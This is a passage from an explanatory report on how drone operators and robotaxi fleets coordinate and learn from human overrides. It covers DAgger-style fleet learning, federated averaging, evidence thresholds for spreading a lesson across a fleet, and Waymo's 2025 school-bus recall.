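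Jessen also found that the provider with the faster connection wins. One provider's flight was always refused until he slowed the other provider's link to the discovery service. A company could gain access to airspace by moving its servers closer to that service, and an attacker could deny a company access by slowing its connection. Jessen ran everything on one computer, so the exact times may not carry over to a real network. But the repeated checks are part of the protocol, so faster computers would only postpone the problem until traffic was heavier. He suggests giving priority to drones that have to replan in flight.

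### Why each drone still has to avoid collisions itself

F3548 estimates that comparing plans before take-off makes midair collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely. This figure comes from a safety model, not collision records, and the standard identifies how many drones take part and how often they leave their plans as the key variables. As a rough calculation, if a share *p* of the drones in an area takes part and encounters are random, both drones in an encounter are participants with probability *p*². With 90% participation, 19% of encounters involve at least one drone outside the system, so even perfect planning would prevent only about four in five collisions. A hundredfold reduction would need about 99.5% participation.

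A server or a group of bidding drones can only settle conflicts between vehicles that send it messages. Birds and construction cranes never take part in these exchanges, and most helicopters don't either. Onboard collision avoidance needs no agreement with the other object, and it still works when the plan is wrong, the wind is too strong or the network is down.

It also works quickly enough. Two drones flying head-on at 15 metres per second each approach each other at a combined 30 metres per second, so if they detect each other at 150 metres, they have five seconds to avoid a collision. During one of the 30-second checks in Jessen's simulation, the distance between them would shrink by 900 metres.

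Designers therefore arrange these methods in layers. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) describes three: planning before the flight, short-range separation during it, and onboard avoidance as the last resort. The middle layer is still underdeveloped. Aircraft can already broadcast their position and identity, but those broadcasts were not designed to convey what an aircraft will do next. F3548 does not cover conflicts in flight. Ryan reports that an American government audit also found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

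An avoidance manoeuvre can also create a new conflict. If the manoeuvre takes the parcel drone outside its planned blocks and the drone's provider cannot find a new plan without overlaps, the flight may have to be treated as a contingency. Two drones can also dodge into each other. Airliners' collision avoidance systems coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Drones without such a link need a common rule, such as both turning right when they meet head-on. Two drones from one fleet running the same software could still collide if both respond to a threat by climbing.

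## How an override on one vehicle changes the whole fleet

At the blocked lane, the ADS would have waited behind the delivery van, but a remote agent sent the car around it. That override helped one car for about a minute. It can change how other cars drive only if the company uses the record of it to produce new software or data. The company can discard or misread the record at several points before then.

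### From one record to a new version

The car has to record the agent's path, the sensor data, the ADS's own plan and what the car did next, in enough detail for somebody to reconstruct the event weeks later. Without the ADS's plan, nobody can tell whether the agent overrode the car or confirmed what it would have done anyway. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for robot arms that marks every moment of a recording with whether the robot or a person was in control.

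A fleet produces more records than people can review. If a service giving 400,000 rides a week received one request per ride, spending two minutes on each would take reviewers more than 13,000 hours a week, or full-time work for over 300 people. So software has to select the records worth reviewing, such as those in which the agent and the ADS disagreed.

The reviewer has an advantage over the agent because the recording shows what happened afterwards. If the van drove off five seconds after the car pulled out, waiting would have been the better plan. It takes a further judgement to decide whether an answer that is sound in one street should apply in others.

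Labelling turns the event into a training example, and one event can support several labels. The agent drew a path without stating a rule, so the path could mean that cars should go round stopped vans, that they should do so after 20 seconds, or that they should do so only when they can see the whole oncoming lane. Liu and colleagues automate part of the labelling with software that marks the stretch just before each human takeover as a failure and trains a second model to predict such failures. This works when people take over because something is going wrong, but if an impatient person takes over from a robot that was only slow, the model will learn to treat caution as failure.

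Engineers then change a rule or retrain the policy, and run the new version in simulation against recorded cases. These should include cases where waiting was right, such as a van that had stopped to let a child cross. Recordings are less useful once the new version behaves differently from the original vehicle. If it pulls out earlier, for example, the recording doesn't show how a cyclist would have reacted, so the simulator has to supply a reaction. A version that passes both the simulations and the company's release tests goes to the fleet as an over-the-air update.

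### Four things that can spread

A retrained policy is only one of the forms in which the lesson from the van could reach other cars.

| What spreads | Example at the blocked lane | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary hazard notice | A van is blocking the eastbound lane at this address | Minutes or hours | Cancel it or let it expire |
| Map edit | This kerb is a loading area where vans often stop | Until someone edits the map again | Restore the earlier map |
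| Hand-written rule | After 20 seconds behind a stationary van, ask to pass it | Until an engineer changes it | Delete the rule |
| Retrained policy | Cars pull out sooner around anything that resembles the van | Until the next version | Return the fleet to an older version, which also removes its other improvements |

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which works like a temporary notice. The confirmation checks that caused the backlog look more like a hand-written rule.

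A wrong notice about the van affects one street for about an hour. A badly retrained policy can change what cars do in places that seem unrelated to the van, and engineers can't find the change by reading the software, because the change consists of small adjustments to millions of numbers. But the cars learn nothing about the next van from a notice about this one, so the agents will get the same request again tomorrow. Hand-written rules are easy to read but cover only the situations someone thought of. Companies that want cars to need less help in new situations therefore have a reason to retrain, despite the risk.

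### Why demonstrations are not enough

The simplest way to train a policy is imitation. Engineers record people doing the task and fit a model that reproduces their actions. But a policy trained only on these recordings tends to drift. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of a car close to the kerb. A small steering error moves the car towards the kerb, where the policy has fewer examples to imitate and is likely to make a bigger error.

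Suppose that the policy makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step of a trip of *T* steps, and that after one mistake it keeps making them until the end. The expected number of bad steps is then roughly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t)\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon T^2$$

If the policy has learned to recover within *k* steps, the number of bad steps falls to about *kεT*. With one mistake per 10,000 steps and a trip of 1,000 steps, a policy that has not learned to recover averages about 50 bad steps per trip, while one that recovers in five steps averages about 0.5. Doubling the length of the trip quadruples the average for the policy that does not recover and doubles it for the one that does.

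Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell published a method for teaching recovery in 2011. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and it works in a loop:

1. Train a policy on human demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, so that it reaches situations its own errors create.
3. Ask an expert what to do in those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to the second step.

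*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference in a simulation. A robot had to cross a maze after training on 100 demonstrations, and the researchers added a sideways wind in one corridor that was absent from the demonstrations. One policy trained only on demonstrations drifted to the wall in that corridor, never returned to the middle, and failed in all 100 trials. A policy of the same type that also learned from corrections succeeded in all 100, without help during the test.

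Like the expert's answers in the third step, overrides come from situations that the policy's own actions led to, but they are a biased sample of those situations. DAgger's expert can label any situation the policy reaches, including those where the policy is confident but wrong, while Waymo's agents answer only when the ADS requests help. Training on their answers may therefore improve how the car handles situations where it already requests help, without correcting the mistakes it makes confidently.

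### Deciding which robot gets a human

The original DAgger pairs one expert with one robot. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extends it to *N* robots and a much smaller number *M* of humans. Each person can help one robot at a time, either by steering it remotely or by resetting it when it is stuck. The software adds everything people do while steering to a common dataset and uses it to keep updating the shared policy.

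A priority function scores each robot according to its situation and the current policy. At every time step, the software assigns people as follows:

1. A person who has started helping a robot stays for a minimum period, which prevents constant switching.
2. After that, the person stays if the robot's priority is still high.
3. Each free person goes to the robot with the highest priority among those without help.
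4. A robot with a priority of zero gets nobody, even if people are free.

The researchers' priority function ranks stuck robots first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots at risk of getting stuck. For an initial period, it skips the stuck robots, because steering a robot produces training data and resetting one does not. This is reasonable in a laboratory, but on a street it would mean leaving a car blocking a junction while an agent helps another car whose problem provides more useful training data. A robotaxi company has to prioritize keeping the road clear, so the overrides it collects will not be the ones that would improve its policy most.

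The allocation is meant to maximise the return on human effort, which is *M*/*N* times the fleet's total reward, divided by one plus the total human effort. Suppose that 10 people supervise 100 robots, which complete 600 tasks with 59 units of help. The score is 0.1 × 600 / 60, or 1. If the policy improves and the same help yields 900 tasks, the score rises to 1.5. In the experiments, each completed task earned one point, and harm lowered the score only by preventing tasks from being completed, so a version for cars would have to subtract harm.

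The simulations used 100 robots and covered humanoid walking, four-legged walking and manipulating a cube with a robot hand. On all three tasks, the researchers' allocation rule completed more tasks than any alternative, with a return on human effort up to 8.8 times as high, though it also led to more resets on the hand task. The rule also did best on the four real arms, which pushed blocks with people helping over the internet, but only by a small margin.

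Hoque and colleagues suggest that the margin was small partly because a person may choose arbitrarily between two equally good pushes. The policy then becomes uncertain about which push to copy and requests help it doesn't need.

### Learning from people who disagree

Suppose one agent always sends cars to the left of an obstacle and another always sends them to the right. Both are correct, but a policy that averages their answers will drive into the obstacle. In Datta and colleagues' maze, such a policy stopped at a fork where half of the demonstrations went up and half went down.

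Implicit interactive fleet learning avoids averaging people's actions. The model gives every possible action *a* in a situation *s* a number called its energy, *E*(*s*, *a*), which is low for actions that resemble what people did. The robot then searches for an action with low energy. Left and right can both have low energy while straight ahead has high energy.

The software also has to recognise when it needs help. It trains two models on different samples of the data and compares them:

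$$D = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_1}\big[E_2(s,a)-E_1(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_2}\big[E_1(s,a)-E_2(s,a)\big]$$

The first term measures how much worse model 2 rates the actions that model 1 rates highly, and the second does the reverse. If both models rate left and right well, *D* is small and the robot continues. In an unfamiliar situation there are no examples to copy and the models usually differ, so *D* is large and the robot gets a higher priority for help.

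The researchers tested this with 100 simulated arms stacking cubes, under 10 programmed supervisors that gripped the cube in four different ways. The fleet stacked an average of 26.7 cubes, compared with 7.0 for the earlier method. The researchers froze the policy during the interventions, so the result shows that the method can handle mixed demonstrations, but not that it learned from overrides. In a test with four real arms, one person pushed blocks clockwise round an obstacle and the other pushed them anticlockwise. The new method completed an average of 36.3 pushes, and the earlier one 7.0. An energy model without any corrections completed 20.3 and needed about as many resets as the full method, so the corrections had not taught the arms to avoid collisions.

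The method is also slow. On the hardware of the time, it took about half a second longer than an ordinary model to choose an action, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels more than six metres in that time. More fundamentally, the method assumes that every supervisor is right or nearly right. It keeps two good answers apart but has no way to reject a bad one, so it would treat the wrong "No" about the school bus in Austin as another acceptable action.

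### Fleets that retrain within hours

Three studies retrained a shared policy on fleets of real two-armed robots made by Agibot. *SOP* (2026), from Agibot, describes a system that streams the robots' recordings to a central server and sends new versions of the policy back. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a different learning method on top of that system. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports the largest fleet of the three.

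| Study | Largest fleet | Tasks | Time on the robots | Human input while retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SOP* | 10 | Restocking shelves, folding laundry, assembling boxes | 3 hours | Corrections | 94% to 98% success |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Eight, including making tea and packing shoes | 4 hours | Corrections and outcome labels | Average score of 95% |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | 96 | Five, including folding clothes and packing phones | About 7 hours in the largest run | Outcome labels and resets | 93.3% to 99.2% success |

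Adding robots made learning faster. On the shelf tasks in *SOP*, one robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success and four robots took 72. Practice also helped much more than extra demonstrations. Success started at about 57% and rose to 61% after another 80 hours of demonstrations, but to 80% after three hours of practice with corrections. The three hours may be clock time for several robots working at once, but even four robots would have produced only 12 hours of experience.

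New versions of the model reach the robots in *SOP* within seconds or tens of seconds, and each robot switches to them between tasks. A correction on one arm can therefore affect the others before anyone has reviewed it. The researchers could accept that because a wrong lesson would result in a badly folded shirt. In a robotaxi fleet, the same process takes days or weeks, mainly because of review and testing.

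Wang and colleagues treat an override differently from DAgger. Under imitation, the human's action is the right answer by definition. In their system it is one more thing that somebody tried. The robot gets a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, whether a robot or a person was acting. From these outcomes, the software estimates the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of each action in each situation, and shifts the original policy π₀ towards actions of higher value:

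$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

A smaller *λ* lets the estimates pull the policy further from its starting point. On the four tasks that each took several minutes, this method scored 91% and a version of DAgger scored 73%. These scores give partial credit for completed steps, so they are not success rates. *SOP*, however, found that an earlier reward-based method did worse than imitating corrections, especially on the shelf tasks. The better way to use an override evidently depends on the task and the details of the method.

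Judging an override by its outcome could protect a fleet from bad advice if the outcome reveals the mistake. On East Oltorf Street, the Waymo car passed the school bus, hit nobody and drove on, so a reward for finishing the trip without a crash would have counted the wrong answer as a success.

### Ninety-six robots without new corrections

*Learning from Fleet Experience* tests whether a fleet can keep improving once people stop correcting it. The researchers first trained a policy for each task on demonstrations, then on human corrections. The robots then worked alone, and people only reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded.

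The software learned by imitating only the fleet's successful attempts. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end and searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained more often on what those robots had done next.

The average success rate across the five tasks was 36.3% after the demonstrations, 81.0% after the corrections and 97.3% after the robots' own practice. The success rate for phone packing, the task with 96 robots, rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in the last stage. The researchers measured each result over 120 attempts on two robots that had not taken part in the training.

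Overrides accounted for nearly three quarters of the total gain. The last stage also depended on them, because a robot that seldom succeeds has few successes to imitate. The robots then removed most of the remaining failures without further corrections. For a company, this suggests that overrides matter most when a service is new or enters unfamiliar conditions, and that their value as training data falls as the policy improves, though people would still have to help stuck vehicles.

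The final policies also succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than six people who steered the robots remotely did on average. Those operators might well have packed a phone perfectly with their own hands, but they had a limited view and an awkward tool, as a vehicle's remote agent does. A vehicle may therefore be able to do better than copy the agent exactly.

In the study, learning from experience sometimes made the policy worse. On the three harder tasks, training on corrections from a single robot could leave it worse than training on demonstrations alone. The researchers suspect that the policy adapted too closely to one workplace and one operator's habits. In a fleet of eight robots, practice without corrections also made the policy worse at two tasks. Even with 16 robots, the success rate for phone packing fell to 64.2% when the software copied successes at random instead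 of looking for those that matched a failure.

The fleet also needed human work to learn. The 96-robot run produced 9,834 attempts, and people had to judge the outcomes and reset the scenes. Judging is easy when the phone is either in the box or not, but a drive in which the car passes a cyclist too closely and arrives on time has no obvious label.

### Sharing what a vehicle learned without sharing the recording

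All three fleets sent their recordings to a central server for training. In federated learning, each vehicle trains its own copy of the policy on its own recordings and sends only the result. A server combines the results into a new shared policy. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published the standard method, federated averaging, in 2017. Its update is a weighted average:

$$w_{\text{new}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k$$

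Here *w*ₖ stands for the numbers that define vehicle *k*'s policy after its local training, *n*ₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and *n* is the total for all *K* vehicles.

In a simple example, a policy has a single number, the time a car waits behind a stopped van before pulling out. Three cars have each trained their copy of the policy on their own events.

| Car | Events | Wait after local training | Contribution to the average |
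|---|---|---|---|
| A, near a school | 100 | 40 seconds | 4 seconds |
| B, on a shopping street | 300 | 20 seconds | 6 seconds |
| C, on an industrial estate | 600 | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |

The new shared wait is 16 seconds. Car A will now wait less than half as long near the school as its own events supported, because the other cars met more vans. Central training on all 1,000 events could easily produce the same wait. But engineers with access to the recordings could notice the school and make the wait depend on it, whereas a federated server receives only the number 40 and a count of 100 from car A.

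The camera images, locations and details of each event stay on the vehicle. This helps privacy, though the numbers a vehicle sends can still reveal something about its recordings. The privacy benefit is smaller for remote assistance, because the car has already sent its images to the agent. Keeping the data on the vehicle also means that nobody at the centre can check whether the human in an override was right, or whether somebody planted a false example.

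Federated learning doesn't necessarily reduce network traffic either. The recording of one phone-packing attempt in the 96-robot study took up 1.58 gigabytes. Wang and colleagues' policy has more than two billion numbers, which would take up over 4 gigabytes at two bytes each. A vehicle would have to learn from several events before sending its whole policy used less data than sending the recordings.

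Federated learning probably makes more sense between companies than between one company's cars. Rivals could improve a shared model without exchanging recordings, and each could review its own overrides before training on them. If one company runs the server for its own cars, the training happens in many places, but the company still decides centrally what the fleet learns.

### What car companies disclose

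Companies have published much more about how remote staff help a vehicle than about what happens to the record of that help. Motional is an exception, having said that reviewed path plans can become training data. Waymo logs and audits its agents' answers for quality control, but this doesn't by itself show which answers enter training. All seven companies withheld how often a human changes the vehicle's plan, so outsiders can't estimate how many overrides any of them could learn from.

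According to Robohub, Elon Musk popularised the term "fleet learning" in 2016, in statements about Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system. Tesla outlined its process to investors in April 2019. Customers' cars sent back selected events, including moments when the driver took over, and engineers used them to train the software. They then ran new software in the background on the cars to compare its output with what happened. That account is old and concerns cars with a driver behind the wheel. A robotaxi's remote operator sees less and usually acts later, so the two kinds of override are not interchangeable as training data.

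Even after a change reaches the whole fleet, the vehicles may not have learned the intended behavior. Waymo's cars, for example, kept passing stopped school buses after the software recall of December 2025.

The experiments on robot arms show that shared policies can improve quickly, but they don't measure road safety. The arms worked at fixed stations with nobody crossing their path, and a failure usually meant an operator had to reset the scene. The experiments also had far too few trials to establish the reliability needed on roads. Even a robot that succeeded in all 120 attempts could have a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%, at the 95% confidence level. In a service that gives 400,000 rides a week, that rate would mean 10,000 failed rides a week.

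## When a fleet should learn from an override

After an incident on a flooded road in April 2026, Waymo tightened its cars' weather controls and changed their maps the same day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). By 20 April, all of the nearly 3,800 affected cars had an interim software update. The rest of the fleet could start avoiding flooded roads without each car having to encounter one first.

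Sharing what one car learns is most valuable for rare dangers. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025. If a danger occurs once every million miles, a fleet of 3,000 cars driving that much meets it about twice a week, while a single car meets it once in nearly 29 years on average. Human drivers mostly have to learn about such dangers individually.

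Withholding a known fix is also hard to defend. People near the cars without it face a risk the company could have removed, and they never agreed to take part. By August 2026, Waymo was deploying cars to 15 American cities, where the cars kept meeting situations they had no script to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). If Waymo didn't share lessons between cities, its cars would repeat the same mistakes in each new city.

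These arguments assume that the company knows what its cars should have done. A single override is often poor evidence of that.

### What an override is evidence of

The human may have been wrong, like the agent in Novi who gave the wrong answer about the school bus, or may have been working from an old image or map. Later review will catch some of these mistakes but can miss those with no visible consequences, like the one in Novi.

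Other overrides are right but have nothing to do with safety. If an agent moves a car forward so that a passenger with luggage doesn't have to step into a puddle, the ADS has made no error that the fleet needs to correct. An override may also reflect a rule that applies only in one place. *Steering Towards Effective Autonomous Vehicle Policy*, an older essay in The Gradient, argues that one driving system cannot serve the whole world because the accepted level of safety varies from place to place. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo whether its cars' approach to school buses varies by location and, if so, why.

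A company could ask agents to record a reason for each override, such as danger, a traffic rule or comfort. This would take a few seconds and would help reviewers decide how widely to apply a lesson. If the reason is local, that is grounds for applying the lesson only in that area, where it can still be useful.

Overrides also come only from cases that somebody noticed. The Austin school district's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo cars. The district found the violations when it reviewed its own video after the incident in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. It had that video because all 519 of its buses had cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A district without cameras might have concluded that it had no problem.

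Because of this bias, a company has reason to look beyond its overrides while still learning from them. NHTSA judged from the single case in Atlanta and the fleet's weekly mileage that similar incidents had likely already happened. A company can make the same inference and search its recordings for similar scenes in which nobody intervened, which would also show how often the cars handled the scene correctly. NHTSA asked Waymo for a related figure, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

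### How sure a company should be

Suppose that a right lesson gains *B* each time a car meets the situation, and a wrong one costs *H*. If the probability that the lesson is right is *p*, spreading it is worthwhile on average when

$$pB > (1-p)H \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

If a wrong lesson does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the company should be more than 90% sure.

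To find *p*, the company starts with the probability *p*₀ that it gave the lesson before anyone intervened. Suppose that each agent supports a right lesson with probability *r* and a wrong one with probability 1 − *r*. After *k* independent agents have supported it, the odds are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{k}$$

If agents are right 80% of the time, each agreeing override multiplies the odds by four. Starting from even odds, one override makes them 4 to 1, or 80%, which is below the threshold. Acting on it would lose an average of *B* per encounter. Two independent overrides make the odds 16 to 1, or about 94%, and acting on them would gain an average of about 0.4*B*.

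A 50% chance that a lesson holds elsewhere is optimistic for many lessons, because an answer that was right for one car may not suit other streets. If only one such lesson in five holds elsewhere, it takes three independent overrides to be more than 90% confident that a given lesson does.

| Agreeing overrides | Independent, even odds at first | Independent, one chance in five at first | Half of all errors from a shared map, even odds at first |
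|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | 86% |

The last column shows what happens when the agents are not independent. Suppose the company's map still marks a kerb as a loading area, but the city has turned it into a school crossing. On different days, two agents each see a van stopped there, assume that someone is unloading it, and send a car around. They agree because the outdated map led both of them to make the same mistake.

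In the table, the map is out of date in 10% of cases and then misleads every agent that uses it. Agents also make their own errors in about 11% of the other cases, which keeps each agent's accuracy at 80%. Two agents will both support a wrong lesson with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11², or about 0.11, and a right one with probability 0.9 × 0.89², or about 0.71. The odds are therefore only 6.4 to 1, and a third agreeing agent doesn't improve them. If every error came from the map, a thousand agreeing agents would provide no more evidence than one.

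A company therefore has to check what the agents had in common before counting overrides as separate evidence. The agents may have used the same map. The same software also shows each of them the same question and camera views, so a misleading question can lead many agents to the same wrong answer.

The threshold depends heavily on what the lesson makes the cars do. If a false report of a flood causes a short detour and a true one prevents a car from stalling in deep water, *H* may be a ninth of *B*. The threshold is then 10%, so a single report is enough. At a school bus, a lesson that makes cars stay stopped needs far less evidence than one that lets them go. But caution can also cause problems, as Waymo's confirmation checks did during the San Francisco blackout.

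### What changes with a bigger fleet

If *N* cars each meet the situation *m* times before the company could correct a mistake, the expected gain from spreading the lesson is

$$N m\,\big[\,pB-(1-p)H\,\big]$$

The number of cars multiplies the whole expression, so it can't turn a gain into a loss, and the threshold is the same for 10 cars as for 3,000. But if the lesson is wrong, the total loss is *NmH*. If each car meets the situation once a week and the company takes eight weeks to find and correct the error, 10 cars will make 80 wrong decisions and 3,000 cars will make 24,000.

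Identical software also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose that 3,000 human drivers each have a 10% chance, independently, of misjudging some new situation. The number who get it wrong will average 300 and almost always fall between 250 and 350. If 3,000 cars instead share a lesson that has a 10% chance of being wrong, either all of them will get it wrong or none will. The average is still 300, but a city can prepare for 300 errors more easily than for a 10% chance of 3,000.

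The rule treats the harm from 3,000 errors as 3,000 times the harm from one. This underestimates the harm if the errors happen together and block ambulances, or if regulators respond by freezing permits for every company, as China did after Wuhan. In either case, a company with a large fleet has good reason to demand more than 90%.

A large fleet can also collect evidence faster. If a danger occurs once every million miles, 3,000 cars driving a total of two million miles a week will typically meet it again within days. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving the same distance per week, would take about 15 weeks. A large company can therefore wait for a second event, unless the first was so serious that it cannot risk another.

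### The school-bus recall

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a fleet-wide change can go wrong. Nothing on record suggests the change came from overrides, but a change learned from overrides would reach the cars the same way.

Waymo designed its ADS to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August 2025 introduced a fault in this feature by changing how the ADS predicted what other road users intended to do. After the release, the ADS sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to get out of the way. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect.

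The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then passed it while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company rolled out a fix between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to conduct a formal recall. Waymo says the defect caused no collisions.

Records from the school district and the NTSB allow a rough comparison of the violations in Austin before and after the fix.

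| Period | What Waymo was doing | Recorded violations in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | Spreading the faulty change, then finding the cause | 14 |
| 6 to 17 November | Rolling out the fix | 5 |
| 18 November to 14 January 2026 | Announcing the recall and testing with the district's buses | 6 |
| After 14 January | Making further changes | At least 1, on 25 March |

The five violations in early November are weak evidence that the fix was not working, although Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers, presented them as proof. Some or all of the five cars may not have had the new software yet. The district's video of the first 19 violations ended on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the rollout continued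 until 17 November. If Waymo told the district on 5 November that the updates were already in place, as the letter says, the company overstated its progress.

The later violations are harder to explain away. On 1 December a car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The district concluded that the changes "did not resolve the issue" (Shepardson, 2025). In early December, it lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different makers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists three later in December and one on 12 January. The NTSB reports another on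 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

The problem most likely had more than one cause. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, so at least seven of the district's first 19 violations had another cause or an unknown one. The defect affected cars that had stopped or were stopping, but the transport director said some cars didn't stop at all. Waymo later told FOX 7 Austin that it had collected data on light patterns with the district. On 12 January, the car requested help because it could not determine whether the bus's signals were active. Both details suggest that the cars had trouble recognising the signals, which a fix to the priority-vehicle feature would not address, though the NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

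Waymo told FOX 7 Austin in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, but the public figures are too few to show whether it had. Before the fix, the district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. The six violations after the fix fell within about eight weeks, of which perhaps three were school holidays. At the old rate, the remaining five or so weeks would have produced about eight violations, so a drop to six could easily be chance. The record since then looks better. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), though schools were closed for part of that time.

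In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency as finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy. That doesn't match the counts from Austin, where most of the recorded violations came before the remedy, so NHTSA probably has other reports or is counting a narrower set of events. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman also thinks the recall did not fully address the problem.

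The recall strongly supports the objection that a change can break behaviour that used to work. The fault appeared only when the new predictions ran together with the priority-vehicle feature, so testing the new predictions alone, or the feature with the old predictions, could have missed it. But refusing all changes would also be unsafe, because the old software had faults too. Waymo has not published what the August release improved, so outsiders can't tell whether it did more harm than good overall.

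The case also shows identical vehicles failing together. An assistant police chief for the district told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of those who received a school-bus citation in the first semester did not get a second, while Waymo had 24. Treating Waymo as a single driver is fair in that its cars share a policy, but unfair in that a fleet meets far more buses than one person does. The shared policy also has an advantage, since one correction fixed the priority-vehicle fault in every car within 12 days of the start of the rollout. Running several versions at once would make it less likely that all the cars fail in the same way, but some people would share the road with the worse version.

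### The people in the recordings

To learn from an override, a company has to keep a recording of it. The people recorded may not know this, and in the school-bus cases they include children. NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it, and for all video of any remote assistance. The Gradient also raises concerns about data collection without consent and about companies' ability to track where their passengers go.

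A company could blur faces, delete recordings after a fixed period and limit who can watch them, but these steps make the data less useful. If the software blurs a child's face, a reviewer can no longer see whether the child was looking at the car. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, proposes letting public authorities or vetted third parties verify that companies collect and use such data ethically. That would protect people better than a company's own promise, and the company would not have to publish the recordings.

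The recordings also capture the agents, and an agent who expects blame for a wrong override may find it safer to approve whatever the car proposes. The company would then lose the disagreements it most needs to study. Keeping the records engineers use for training separate from those managers use for discipline would reduce this pressure, though the company would still have to act on serious or repeated mistakes.

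### Smaller steps than a fleet-wide change

A company has options between permanently changing every car and ignoring the override, which affect different parts of the decision rule.

| Option | What it changes | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional limit | Fewer cars follow the lesson (*N*) | Local rules and road layouts | Other regions go without a lesson that may be right |
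| Expiry date | Each car follows it for less time (*m*) | Roadworks, floods, special events | The danger may outlast the date |
| Confirmation by several events | The company becomes surer (*p*) | Lessons that would be costly if wrong | Delay, and false confidence if the events share a source |
| Sharing the hazard but not a new behaviour | A mistake costs less (*H*) | Facts about a place | Cars may still handle the hazard badly |

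A regional limit or an expiry date reduces the total loss from a wrong lesson and the total gain from a right one in the same proportion. If a lesson doesn't pass the threshold for the whole fleet, it usually doesn't pass for one city either, unless the company has reason to think it fits that city better. Such limits still keep a mistake small while evidence comes in. Confirmation and hazard sharing can allow a lesson to pass that would otherwise fail.

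Sharing only the hazard is often the best immediate response. A car can avoid a flooded street without knowing how to drive through it. Waymo restricted its cars in bad weather before it had a permanent fix for flooded roads, and it had yet to describe one when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. Sharing only the hazard works less well for school buses, which move, stop for a minute or so and can appear on almost any street.

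A company can also limit its service until it understands a fault. When Waymo's cars had trouble in construction zones, the company restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes, according to the recall report published by NHTSA (2026). It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. Waymo may have lifted the restriction too soon. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) says California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after cars entered closed sections, but this is a single second-hand report from an Albanian news site.

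Waymo was less willing to restrict its service around schools. Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Atlanta's made a similar request, according to Education Week (2026). In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. Talk1370 reports that Waymo refused Austin's request.

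Waymo's best argument was that its cars are safer than human drivers. Its chief safety officer said the cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If that is right and people switched to human-driven cars during those hours, pedestrians could be worse off. But the figure is the company's own and covers driving in general, so it doesn't show that the cars are safer around school buses.

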